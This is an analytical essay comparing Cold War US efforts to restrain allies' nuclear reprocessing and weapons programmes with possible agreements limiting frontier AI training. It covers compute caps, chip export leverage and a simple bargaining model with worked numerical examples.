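The Tokai reprocessing plant was harder to oppose than the Korean one because Japan had already built it. According to the State Department's 1980 *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, the United States had also urged Japan in the late 1960s to build it. In early 1977 the new Carter administration turned against reprocessing as the plant was nearing completion. Prime Minister Fukuda called the issue a matter of life and death for Japan, which relied heavily on Middle Eastern oil. Washington's legal leverage came from a clause requiring both governments to agree that inspectors could effectively safeguard American fuel in the plant.

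Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, set out three ways to let Japan operate it:

- Japan could run the plant as designed on a limited amount of fuel while the IAEA tested better safeguards. This would add about $15 million and up to six months.
- Japan could run it as designed on about 70 tons of fuel and then carry out a large experiment in co-processing, which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium. This could cost up to $380 million, including debt and interest.
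- Japan could wait until engineers had modified the plant for co-processing only, at a cost of up to $400 million.

The officials expected Japan to refuse to convert the plant before starting it. Conversion could void the French builder's warranties, and the United States had not co-processed fuel itself or required the Europeans to do so. The officials also acknowledged that few experts thought co-processing added much protection. Carter chose the limited run followed by the experiment, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018).

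He also wanted promises about Japan's wider programme. His instructions, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*, were to get Japan to separate only as much plutonium as its advanced reactor research needed, accept continuous inspection and postpone major steps towards a second, much larger plant.

During the talks, Japan asked for two years to decide on co-processing. In exchange, it offered to delay building a plant for turning plutonium into solid form, although it had already paid a West German firm $5 million of the $15 million price. The plant could not have handled a mixture of uranium and plutonium, according to an American cable in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, so building it would have suggested that Japan never meant to switch. The delay made Japan's promise more believable because it required Japan to give something up.

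The final agreement allowed Japan to reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel and required it to store the plutonium for an initial two years, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*. By November 1980 Japan had used about 79 tonnes of the allowance and was preparing to start another batch that would take it over the limit. American officials feared serious damage to relations if the plant had to shut down partway through, and they were inclined to allow another 99 tonnes.

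The National Security Archive's *US Japan negotiations over reprocessing plutonium use opening moves 1981 1982* (2019) describes how the Reagan administration relaxed American control over Japan's reprocessing plant in October 1981. A later agreement, approved by Congress in 1988, gave Japan general advance consent to reprocess. By 2017 Japan owned about 48 tons of plutonium with no clearly defined use. The 1977 compromise had gained some time, but once the plant was running, Washington had to choose between a crisis with an ally and a looser limit each time Japan's reprocessing allowance ran low.

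### What each request would mean for AI

Nuclear agreements could ban a recognisable type of plant. A data centre that trains a frontier model may look much the same as one that runs models for customers, so an AI agreement would have to define its limits by something other than the type of facility.

| Request | Possible AI version | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| Renunciation | No models above an agreed capability level | Developers may not know a model's capabilities until they have trained it |
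| Numerical cap | A ceiling on compute per training run, or on installed chips | Better algorithms, and compute rented abroad |
| Moratorium | No training runs above a ceiling for several years | The partner can build data centres and train staff in the meantime |
| Shared or foreign-run facility | Only an approved operator may run large clusters of chips | The partner's developers may still train there as customers |
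| Inspected operation | Frontier training continues, with risk assessments and outside tests | The partner keeps the capacity and can expel the inspectors |

A ceiling on training compute is the easiest of these to specify, because governments already use compute thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) as an emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards.

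Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect this to make any fixed threshold outdated soon. For example, if efficiency doubled every year, a partner under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP could after three years train a model that had once needed eight times as much compute. They suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using tests that show when developers have reached a known level of performance with less compute. A partner that had agreed to one number might well resent having to accept a lower one each year.

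How much better algorithms weaken a fixed training ceiling depends on why the supplier wants restraint. If it fears a particular dangerous capability, the ceiling protects it less every year. If it fears a race, the ceiling may still keep the partner well behind, because the supplier benefits from better algorithms too. In either case, the supplier could not rely on the ceiling to control how the partner uses finished models. The partner could cheaply adapt a strong foreign model with public weights, or run many copies of a permitted model at once.

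A cap on installed chips is easier to observe than a cap on training, but it also limits ordinary services that run on the same hardware. If the cap counts chips, the partner can do far more within it by installing newer ones, much as the Hyunmoo-4 fitted within the range limit. A cap on combined processing speed avoids that but ignores memory speed and the connections between chips, which Al Ramiah and colleagues consider too complicated and variable to serve as the main trigger for a limit.

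A limit that applies only within the partner's borders, as the UAE's nuclear renunciation did, would not stop a company from renting compute in another country and training its model there. The partner could promise to restrict its companies wherever they train, but it would then depend on foreign cloud providers to know what those companies were doing. Putting an approved foreign operator in charge of the partner's domestic clusters would also fail to cover training abroad.

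A limit on capabilities comes closest to what the supplier fears. It would cover a dangerous model however little compute the developer used and wherever it trained the model. But Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find failures nobody has thought of. A developer might also discover that it had broken the limit only after building the model, and its government would then have to delete or lock up a valuable asset.

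### A worked example of a compute cap

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. An aggregate TPP of 12 million, a figure used in American chip licensing, equals about 758 H100s.

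If those chips run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed, the calculation is:

758 × (9.89×10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.776×10⁶) ≈ 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP

The largest training run for which the research organisation Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would take about 163,000 H100s, 215 times as many as the 758 chips. Those chips would need about 53 years to complete it. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which the 758 chips could match in a little over two years.

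| Compute in one training run | H100s needed for 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP | 758 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 163,000 |

A partner with fewer chips can make up for it by training longer. Over 180 days, it would need only about 16,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap on chips therefore has to account for the longest training run a developer would accept.

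Limits on a cluster's speed and on a training run's total compute can also be badly matched. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a run as examples of thresholds in regulatory proposals. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would finish the run in about three days. If a supplier adopted both numbers as caps, the cluster limit would do almost nothing to enforce the training limit.

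The frontier is also advancing, so a ceiling that looked generous to an ally in 2025 could leave it far behind within five years. In 2024 Belfield thought a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030, 400 times Epoch's 2025 figure.

### Proposals to trade chips for restraint

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries without approved frontier regulation. A new international agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set the standards and monitor compliance. Belfield takes the idea from the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. He expects the incentive to last because chips become outdated quickly, so a country cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling them.

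Requiring partners to meet these standards would ask fairly little of most allies. A country that met them could buy large numbers of chips and train frontier models, as long as its regulators stopped excessively risky runs from going ahead. This is equivalent to inspected operation in the nuclear precedents, and an ally could comply without shrinking its programme. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also cites a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for a "jurisdictional certification approach".

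The global regime that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose is much stricter. It would use licences, export controls and limits on chip production to prevent anyone from training a model above a compute threshold. The production limits would fall heavily on Taiwan and South Korea, which make the most advanced chips. But the United States, as the supplier, would also have to stop training such models, so its allies would not be giving up something it kept. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume governments are ready to agree to this.

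A shared facility is a middle course. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private project at heavily secured sites, and eventually merge their remaining projects into it. An ally would give up its separate frontier programme in exchange for a share in the joint one. This resembles the regional reprocessing plant that the United States offered South Korea, except that the joint project would include the American programme. Much would depend on how much say the allies had, since the United States would lead the project.

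### The fairness objection

The partner can object that the supplier is keeping what it asks others to give up, unless the supplier accepts the same limit. Belfield expects his agreement to face a criticism often made of the NPT, that it unfairly allows only some countries to have a dangerous capability. He replies that chip controls already exist, and that his proposal would at least give excluded countries a way to get chips. That is a reasonable answer to China but a poor one to an ally that can already buy the chips, because a new condition would leave that ally worse off unless it got something in return.

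Gerard Smith, Carter's nonproliferation ambassador, was blunter in 1980. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that American nuclear policy had always discriminated, for example by trying to prevent reprocessing in Argentina and Brazil while condoning it in Japan. If the United States refused to discriminate, he wrote, it would have to either stop exporting or treat Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany. His argument is a good reason to treat risky countries differently from safe ones, but it is awkward to use for restraining a close ally, because Smith was arguing for giving Japan more freedom.

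The supplier can also accept limits of its own. Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, and the State Department thought this would influence other countries more than anything else Washington did. The sacrifice was unequal, because the United States needed the plutonium less than Japan did and already had nuclear weapons. If an American government obeyed the training ceiling it proposed to an ally, it would give up much more than Carter did, and the ally would have more reason to believe the request was about safety.

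But in the nuclear cases, partners complained at least as much about how the United States treated its other partners. South Korea cited the treatment of Japan in 1975, and Japan cited that of Western Europe in 1977. Forty years later, South Korea was still asking why it could not reprocess fuel as Japan did. The UAE agreement addressed this by promising terms no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own, though the United States does not have to agree to a change. The United States also promised not to withhold consent to gain a commercial advantage.

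A supplier could fairly easily put similar promises into an AI agreement, and they would ease some of the suspicion that it only wants to protect its own companies. But the equal-terms promise would make later bargaining harder, because any concession to one ally would give the others grounds to ask for the same.

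## Estimating whether the leverage is strong enough

A partner will usually accept a restraint condition only if refusing would cost it more than its own programme is worth. As a rough model, the partner yields when

p × (1 − r) × B + S > V

The supplier threatens to withhold a benefit worth B, such as a reactor loan or a supply of chips. The partner could replace a share r of that benefit elsewhere, so it would lose only (1 − r) × B. It must also judge p, the chance that the supplier will carry out the threat. S is the value of any compensation for agreeing, and V is the value the partner's government places on its programme, including security and prestige.

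If the partner refuses, it keeps its programme but loses p × (1 − r) × B on average. If it agrees, it gives up V and receives S. Writing the terms down shows which facts a supplier needs to know, even though governments don't decide by adding up such sums.

Suppliers can easily overstate B by counting the full face value of a loan that the partner would have to repay, such as the one for Kori-2. They can also overstate S by counting compensation that the partner would get anyway. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues' (2019) roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Andrew Coe argues that American inducements failed to stop the French and Pakistani nuclear programmes because both governments expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up the bomb. Miller had read the same cases as evidence that inducements work less well than sanctions.

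### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the supplier can withhold a benefit worth $10 billion and that the partner values its programme at $5 billion. The table shows how much compensation the supplier would have to add.

| Chance of the threat being carried out (p) | Share replaceable elsewhere (r) | Expected loss from refusing | Compensation must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
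| 0.5 | 0.6 | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | $6.3 billion | Nothing |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

If the partner can replace 60% of the benefit, it stands to lose only $4 billion even when it is certain the supplier will carry out the threat, so the supplier also has to offer something. If the partner thinks the supplier is only 50% likely to follow through, the threat alone is not enough, even if the partner can replace none of the benefit.

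### The supplier's cost of carrying out a threat

If the supplier carries out a threat, its exporters also lose the sale and perhaps later ones, and its relations with the partner suffer. By then the partner has already refused, so the threat has failed. The supplier may still carry it out to show other partners that it acts on its threats, or because it does not want to support a programme it considers dangerous. The partner's estimate of p depends on whether it thinks those reasons outweigh the harm to the supplier.

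Suppose, in the same example, that carrying out the threat is worth $4 billion to the supplier, and that the partner thinks the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $8 billion. Then p is 0.5. If the partner thinks the cost could be as high as $16 billion, p falls to 0.25. With r at 0.3, the supplier would then have to offer more than $3.25 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

A law that requires the supplier to cut off support can raise p, because officials can no longer back down to avoid the losses from a cutoff. Compensation has a different drawback, since the supplier must pay it every time the bargain succeeds, though only then.

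### Evidence from nuclear sanctions

The best statistical evidence on this kind of pressure comes from attempts to stop countries building nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He concluded that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred countries from starting weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. Countries that depended most on the United States for their economy and security were the most likely to be deterred. In his later book, Miller measured this dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops.

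The sanctions Washington actually imposed succeeded in only three of 22 cases (14%), according to Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, who draws on Miller's book. The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Sanctions in general seem to do somewhat better. The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott put their success rate at 34% between 1900 and 1990, and at 24% for those imposed after 1973.

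Counting only imposed sanctions is misleading, however, because countries deterred by the threat are never sanctioned. Suppose 20 countries want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 20%, although the prospect or use of sanctions had stopped 16 of the 20 countries. Researchers call this a selection problem. The countries that are sanctioned knew the risk and accepted it, so they are unusually hard to dissuade.

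The history fits this explanation. Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's Nicholas Miller. But this comparison could overstate the threat's effect, since some countries would have stayed out even without it. If the threat mattered, countries that relied on the United States should have become less likely to seek the bomb after the threat became credible, and Miller (2014) found in his dissertation that they did.

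The effect of the threat is still hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the same decade. The NPT came into force in 1970, and supplier countries began to coordinate their restrictions on nuclear exports in the mid-1970s. Miller's results hold whether or not he controls for NPT membership, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty's existence may have changed the behaviour of both members and non-members, and that this effect would overlap in time with the American laws. His objection weakens the claim that sanctions policy caused most of the decline, but it doesn't explain why dependence on the United States in particular made a difference.

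Imposed sanctions can still work if they come as a surprise. Fuhrmann explains that South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the American laws existed and did not expect to be punished. Today's allies with frontier AI programmes also began them without reason to expect that Washington would demand restraint, so an American threat might have more effect on them than the 14% figure suggests. But they have already invested in companies and staff, and would find it harder to stop than a country that had only considered a programme.

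### Why allies concede more but receive fewer threats

A theory by the political scientist Daniel Drezner helps explain why threats against allies are uncommon. A government that expects further conflict with the country threatening it has reason to resist, because any concession may strengthen an opponent and invite more demands. An ally has less to fear from either, so it will give way under pressure that an adversary would endure.

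The same expectations affect the government making the threat. It may accept a loss to weaken an adversary, but it gains nothing by weakening an ally. It will therefore threaten an ally only when the ally would lose a great deal and the government itself would lose little. Drezner's theory predicts that economic pressure works best against allies, the countries that governments are least willing to use it on.

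In the bargaining condition, friendship lowers V because the ally worries less about what its concession will lead to. It may also lower p, because the ally knows how reluctant the supplier is to hurt it. The balance could change if the supplier made demands often, because an ally that expected a new condition with every shipment would have reason to resist the first one, much as an adversary would.

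Researchers also have few cases to learn from, and these are unlikely to be typical, because governments probably threatened allies mainly when they expected to win or thought the issue unusually important. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues note that studies of sanctions in general disagree about what makes them succeed. They analysed threats as well as imposed sanctions, partly to find out why the studies disagree.

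### Military protection as leverage

A country that protects its allies can also threaten to stop. Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), argues that American security guarantees alone did not keep West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons. His evidence is a detailed history of that one country from 1954 to 1969. He also finds that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

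Gerzhoy argues that a threatened country can never be sure its protector will stay. To stop that country from building nuclear weapons, the protector must threaten to abandon it and promise to keep protecting it if it complies. The threat works only if the country depends heavily on that protection.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found the West German evidence convincing but asked how much reassurance an ally needs. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and had a formal treaty guarantee, yet it became interested in nuclear weapons again when President Johnson dropped a plan for a nuclear force under shared NATO control. Miller also asked why allies did not foresee American pressure and avoid starting their programmes. He suggested that Washington had not yet earned a reputation for enforcing nonproliferation, which is consistent with his findings about the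 1970s.

Reassurance matters because the simple condition assumes that a partner that agrees will keep its benefits. If it thinks it may lose them anyway, it has less reason to agree. Let q be the chance of losing them after complying. The partner then weights its loss by p − q instead of p. In the earlier example with r at 0.3, raising q from zero to 0.2 cuts the expected loss the partner avoids by complying from $3.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The supplier must then offer more than $2.9 billion, nearly twice as much as before. Miller (2019) suggests that government export credits and guarantees could make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful after a deal, which would help lower q.

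Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* finds that American coercion played a smaller role in restraining allies' nuclear programmes than many scholars assume, and that it is easier to prevent an ally from starting a programme than to stop one it has started. The book examines West Germany, Japan and South Korea at length and five other allies more briefly. According to a summary in HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka also thinks an ally's economic or technological reliance works better to halt or reverse a programme. This is more encouraging for a government that controls chips than for one that can only threaten to withdraw troops. Lanoszka and Gerzhoy both studied West Germany and disagree about how much coercion mattered, so even the best-documented cases leave room for judgement.

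### The decline of American nuclear leverage

Leverage that works in one decade may disappear in the next, as Peter Tzeng argued about nuclear trade in a 2013 article in the *Nonproliferation Review*. He used hundreds of unpublished declassified documents and data he requested from EXIM to study American attempts to stop Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from buying sensitive nuclear technology in the 1970s. The United States had something concrete to withhold in each case, but Tzeng concluded that its leverage through nuclear technology, finance and fuel had since diminished so much that it could no longer apply the same pressure.

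The United States has lost most of its share of reactor exports. Center on Global Energy Policy's *Comparing Government Financing of Reactor Exports* (2022) cites EXIM's estimate that American companies had almost the entire non-Communist market between 1955 and 1965 but only 60% by 1974. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* gives their share of reactor exports in that market as 86% in 1970–73 and 39% in 1978–80. The two sets of figures are not fully consistent, but both show a steep fall. The United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors on which construction had begun since 2000, while Russia and China together supplied 19.

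American finance became less important too. According to its 1974 annual report, EXIM had financed 37 power reactors in 11 countries. The Center on Global Energy Policy found no case since the 1970s of EXIM financing an American reactor for a country that did not already have one. Meanwhile, Russia offered Bangladesh up to $11.38 billion for a nuclear plant, covering up to 90% of each contract at no more than 4% interest. A customer with an offer like that would lose little if EXIM refused to lend.

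Fuel followed a similar course. In the mid-1970s the United States ran out of spare enrichment capacity and could not take on new foreign customers. It left the enrichment business in 2013, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*.

The United States weakened its leverage as a nuclear supplier partly by using it. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress set stricter conditions on nuclear exports than most competing suppliers did. Kissinger warned the Senate that further restrictions could reduce American influence over other countries' programmes. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency, could not measure the overall effect, but it found that the new policies were a significant reason American companies had lost contracts in Brazil and Iran. Domestic opposition and rising costs weakened the American position at least as much. American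 utilities had 125 new nuclear plants planned in 1974 but only two by 1984, so manufacturers had little business at home to support their exports.

The decline may not be permanent, and EXIM can still lend on a large scale. It offered $5 billion of debt to help finance American reactors in China, though China chose not to borrow, and in 2019 it approved $4.7 billion for a gas project in Mozambique. Third Way's *Nuclear Export Financing Today and Tomorrow* describes a package that American agencies put together for Westinghouse reactors in Poland. The US government has told its finance agencies to promote nuclear exports, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *The Window is Here for U.S. Nuclear Energy Exports*, although China and Russia still dominate the market.

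The United States kept some influence over nuclear programmes after losing the reactor market. Miller's measure of dependence includes trade, aid and troops, none of which requires the partner to buy an American reactor. Tzeng's argument is therefore strongest for bargains that rely on nuclear supplies alone. Even in the 1970s, those supplies did not guarantee success. Richard Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, reviewed American efforts involving Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan and concluded that optimism about them was misplaced.

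Competition among suppliers can also weaken a country's leverage in ways it cannot prevent alone. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that without a cartel to regulate nuclear transfers, more suppliers will enter the market and compete harder for buyers. Each new supplier raises r for every customer, so a government can keep its leverage only if rival suppliers also restrict their exports.

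### Applying the condition to AI chips

AI chips differ from the Kori-2 loan in one way that helps the supplier. South Korea could have run its plutonium plant without the American reactor, but a frontier AI programme runs on the same chips that the United States might withhold. If Washington carried out its threat, the partner would lose part of the programme it had refused to give up. Assuming that it could replace the same share of chips for this programme as for everything else, the condition becomes:

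p × (1 − r) × (B + V) + S > V

With the earlier illustrative figures and r at 0.3, the expected loss rises from $3.5 billion to $5.25 billion, which is enough without compensation. At r = 0.6, the supplier would have to offer more than $2 billion instead of $3 billion. If a partner depended completely on American chips, the supplier could stop its frontier programme by denying supply, and would need a bargain mainly to preserve the rest of the trade.

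American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, which suggests that r is low at present. But market share measures what customers bought while American chips were available, and r depends on what they could get without them. If a partner wanted 100,000 American chips a year and rival suppliers could sell it 30,000 chips, each half as powerful, it could replace 15% of the computing power, whatever those suppliers' share of the world market.

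Better algorithms could reduce the damage further by letting the partner do more with the chips it has. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is therefore outdated. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model despite American restrictions. But it also accepts that the restrictions have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

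To estimate B, an analyst could start with the number of chips the partner wants. The largest training run with a published estimate would take about 163,000 H100s if it lasted 90 days. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would cost $4.9 billion. B is what the partner would gain from the chips after paying for them, so the $4.9 billion measures the size of the order rather than B.

A ban on new sales would also take time to have its full effect, because the partner could keep using the chips it had already installed. If American chips brought a partner a net benefit of $3 billion a year for five years, that benefit would have a present value of about $11.4 billion at a 10% discount rate. If the partner's existing stock of chips protected it fully for the first two years, a ban would cost it only about $6.2 billion of that.

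The partner's beliefs about American policy are harder to estimate. Chatham House calls recent chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says it has made planning very uncertain for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. A partner that has watched the rules change repeatedly may doubt that Washington will carry out a threat, which lowers p. It may also doubt that complying will protect it from the next change, which raises q.

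Threats can also make the partner value its own programme more. Chatham House links the growth of national AI initiatives to countries' reluctance to rely on technology they do not control. In the original worked example, with r at 0.3, suppose a firmer threat raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 but also raises V from $5 billion to $6.5 billion. The supplier must then offer more than $1.6 billion, slightly more than before.

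| Term | What public information can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| B | Chip orders and planned data centres | The partner's gain beyond the price it pays |
| r | Market shares and rivals' output | What rivals would sell to this partner, and how well its software would run on their chips |
| p and q | Laws, past enforcement and official statements | What the partner's leaders believe |
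| S | The terms of published agreements | Private promises, and what the partner would have received anyway |
| V | Budgets and national AI strategies | The security and prestige its leaders expect |

A supplier cannot get p, q or V directly from public sources, because they are judgements made inside the partner's government. Historians still cannot establish how Park Chung-hee weighed them half a century ago. The supplier can instead estimate how valuable a programme its threat could outweigh without compensation. Suppose B is $6.2 billion and r is 0.15, as in the examples above, and compliance would fully protect the partner's supplies. If p is 0.2, the threat alone outweighs a programme worth up to about $1.3 billion. If p is 0.8, the limit is about $13 billion. For a close ally, p is probably closer to 0.2, since cutting off Britain or Japan would cost American companies large sales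 and damage alliances that Washington relies on for many other purposes.

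## When the partner can buy elsewhere or build its own

The share of a withheld benefit that a partner can replace (r in the bargaining condition) can jump within months if another country agrees to sell, or rise over years if the partner builds its own industry. The United States faced both problems in the 1960s and 1970s. West Germany and France were ready to sell nuclear plants that Washington did not want to spread, and France set out to build a computer industry around the time Washington refused to let it buy large American computers.

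### West Germany's sale to Brazil

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. Brazil had not joined the NPT, and the package would have let it make and recycle its own fuel.

Until then Brazil had been an American customer, and Westinghouse was building the country's first power reactor. But in 1974 the United States ran short of enrichment capacity and made almost half of its pending fuel requests conditional, including Brazil's. A country planning a series of reactors could no longer count on American fuel. The West German reactor maker, Kraftwerk Union, needed export orders, and its government would let it offer fuel technology that Washington would not let American companies sell. Officials could have seen both facts before the sale.

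The Ford administration would have liked West Germany to leave the enrichment and reprocessing plants out of its deal with Brazil, but it put most of its effort into safeguards, with some success. An ordinary IAEA agreement would have covered only what West Germany supplied. West Germany also required inspections of any plant Brazil built in the next twenty years that used the same physical or chemical process as a German one.

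The Carter administration went further when it took office in January 1977, pressing Bonn to withhold the sensitive technology altogether. It had little to threaten Brazil with. The obvious threat was to cut off American fuel, but the German deal would in theory eventually give Brazil enough enrichment capacity to fuel its own two reactors, reducing its need for American supplies.

West Germany issued the export licences for its Brazilian contract in April 1977. It had signed the contract, its industry needed the work, and it had already accepted the safeguards the United States asked for in 1975. It could also cite the NPT's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In June 1977 it said it would license no more exports of reprocessing technology, but it exempted the Brazilian contract.

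The deal achieved much less than either side had feared or hoped. Brazil finished only one of the eight reactors in the following forty years, and the German enrichment process never became economic. In 1978, Brazil started a secret programme outside safeguards. Historians do not know whether it used the German blueprints. The programme enriched uranium with centrifuges, not the process West Germany had sold, so the twenty-year clause did not cover it. Brazil had originally asked the European consortium Urenco for centrifuges, but settled for the German process because the Dutch government vetoed the export.

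### The French plant for Pakistan

Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, the company that was to build South Korea's reprocessing plant, also agreed in October 1974 to build one for Pakistan. This time the United States tried inducements as well as threats. In 1976 Kissinger offered Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto A-7 attack aircraft if he gave up the plant. Bhutto did not accept, and in August the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, publicly rejected an American proposal for three-way talks on the contract.

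Chirac left office later that month, and President Giscard d'Estaing took closer control of nuclear exports. In December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, though it kept the Pakistani contract. Carter dropped the aircraft offer in 1977. That autumn the United States cut off economic aid, as the new Glenn amendment required, but Pakistan still would not cancel the contract.

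France then proposed changing the design so that the plant would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium, a method called co-processing that Carter's officials had considered for Tokai. Pakistan refused, which made it harder to believe that the country wanted the plant only for electricity. France withdrew in the summer of 1978, and in August the United States prepared to resume aid.

By then, American pressure on Pakistan had failed for two years. Much as in South Korea, the plant stopped when France, the seller, changed its mind, and France had its own reasons. India's 1974 nuclear test had made the American and French governments more worried about their exports and had strengthened the officials in each who wanted tighter rules. American diplomacy helped those officials, but it is hard to say how much.

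Unlike South Korea, Pakistan had another route to a bomb. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan returned from the Netherlands in late 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuges, and Pakistan began buying parts for an enrichment plant from European companies while the French contract was still in force. France's withdrawal therefore did not cause the enrichment programme, but it gave Pakistan more reason to rely on enrichment. The United States stopped aid again in April 1979, this time over enrichment. By then Pakistan was buying components from many companies and assembling the plant itself, so no foreign government could cancel the whole project.

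### What the supplier guidelines left open

The main nuclear suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 to stop buyers from playing them off against each other. They agreed on common guidelines early in 1976 and published them in 1978. Each supplier was supposed to require IAEA safeguards on every item on an agreed list, and on plants that copied the sensitive technology it sold. It was also supposed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants at all.

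France mattered most because it had stayed outside the NPT and was selling reprocessing plants. According to the summary of a British Foreign Office letter published as *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), French officials privately told the Americans that they would go further than asked on one point, by requiring a buyer to put any future reprocessing plant under safeguards even if the buyer built it without outside help. The Americans were relieved and decided to tell nobody, for fear of offending the French. A supplier may find it easier to tighten its rules if it doesn't seem to be obeying a competitor.

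The guidelines worked rather like the OECD's limits on export credit. Members agreed not to compete by offering safeguards below a set minimum, so a buyer had less to gain by shopping around for weak ones. But the guidelines were not legally binding, and each seller judged for itself how much restraint to show. Until the suppliers closed the gap in 1992, a member could still sell to a country that kept some of its own nuclear plants closed to inspectors. That year they also agreed on controls for dual-use goods, such as many of the machine tools and components a centrifuge plant needs. For most of the years between the guidelines and these controls, a determined buyer could obtain the parts for a plant that no member would sell it complete.

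### The American computers France could not buy

France is the rival seller in these cases, but in the 1960s it was the buyer. In August 1963, President Kennedy decided to make American help to France conditional on French nuclear policy conforming to American atomic law and on France's integration into NATO (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013, *Les supercalculateurs*). This nearly amounted to requiring restraint of the French nuclear force, and President de Gaulle had no intention of accepting it.

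In April 1964 the policy became simply to deny supply. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) barred American assistance to French nuclear warheads and strategic delivery systems, including sales of equipment likely to significantly affect their timing, quality or cost. Its terms also required that ordinary cooperation not suffer unduly, so officials had to decide how to treat goods useful for both weapons and ordinary purposes.

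Large computers were the hardest case. Two sales to France were pending in the winter of 1964–65. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk wondered whether blocking them would slow the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade, but put off his answer. In the same letter he recommended letting France have 63 kg of enriched uranium because, unlike the computers, the United States had promised it in a 1959 agreement, and a refusal would look like bad faith.

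Washington refused a licence soon afterwards. Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal to May 1965, after the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, had taken an interest in the new Control Data 6000 series. *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (Beltran and Griset, 2006) dates the refusal to deliver a Control Data 6600 to May 1966, when relations were already bad because de Gaulle was pulling French forces out of NATO's integrated command. In July 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry.

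If the refusal came in May 1966, planning had started too early for the plan to be a direct response to it. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, cites government files from January 1964 on the troubles of Bull, the leading French computer maker, and a note of June 1965 on how to develop a computer industry. The American company General Electric took control of Bull in 1964, and IBM dominated the market. Beltran and Griset give Bull's takeover and the need for computing power as reasons the government moved faster.

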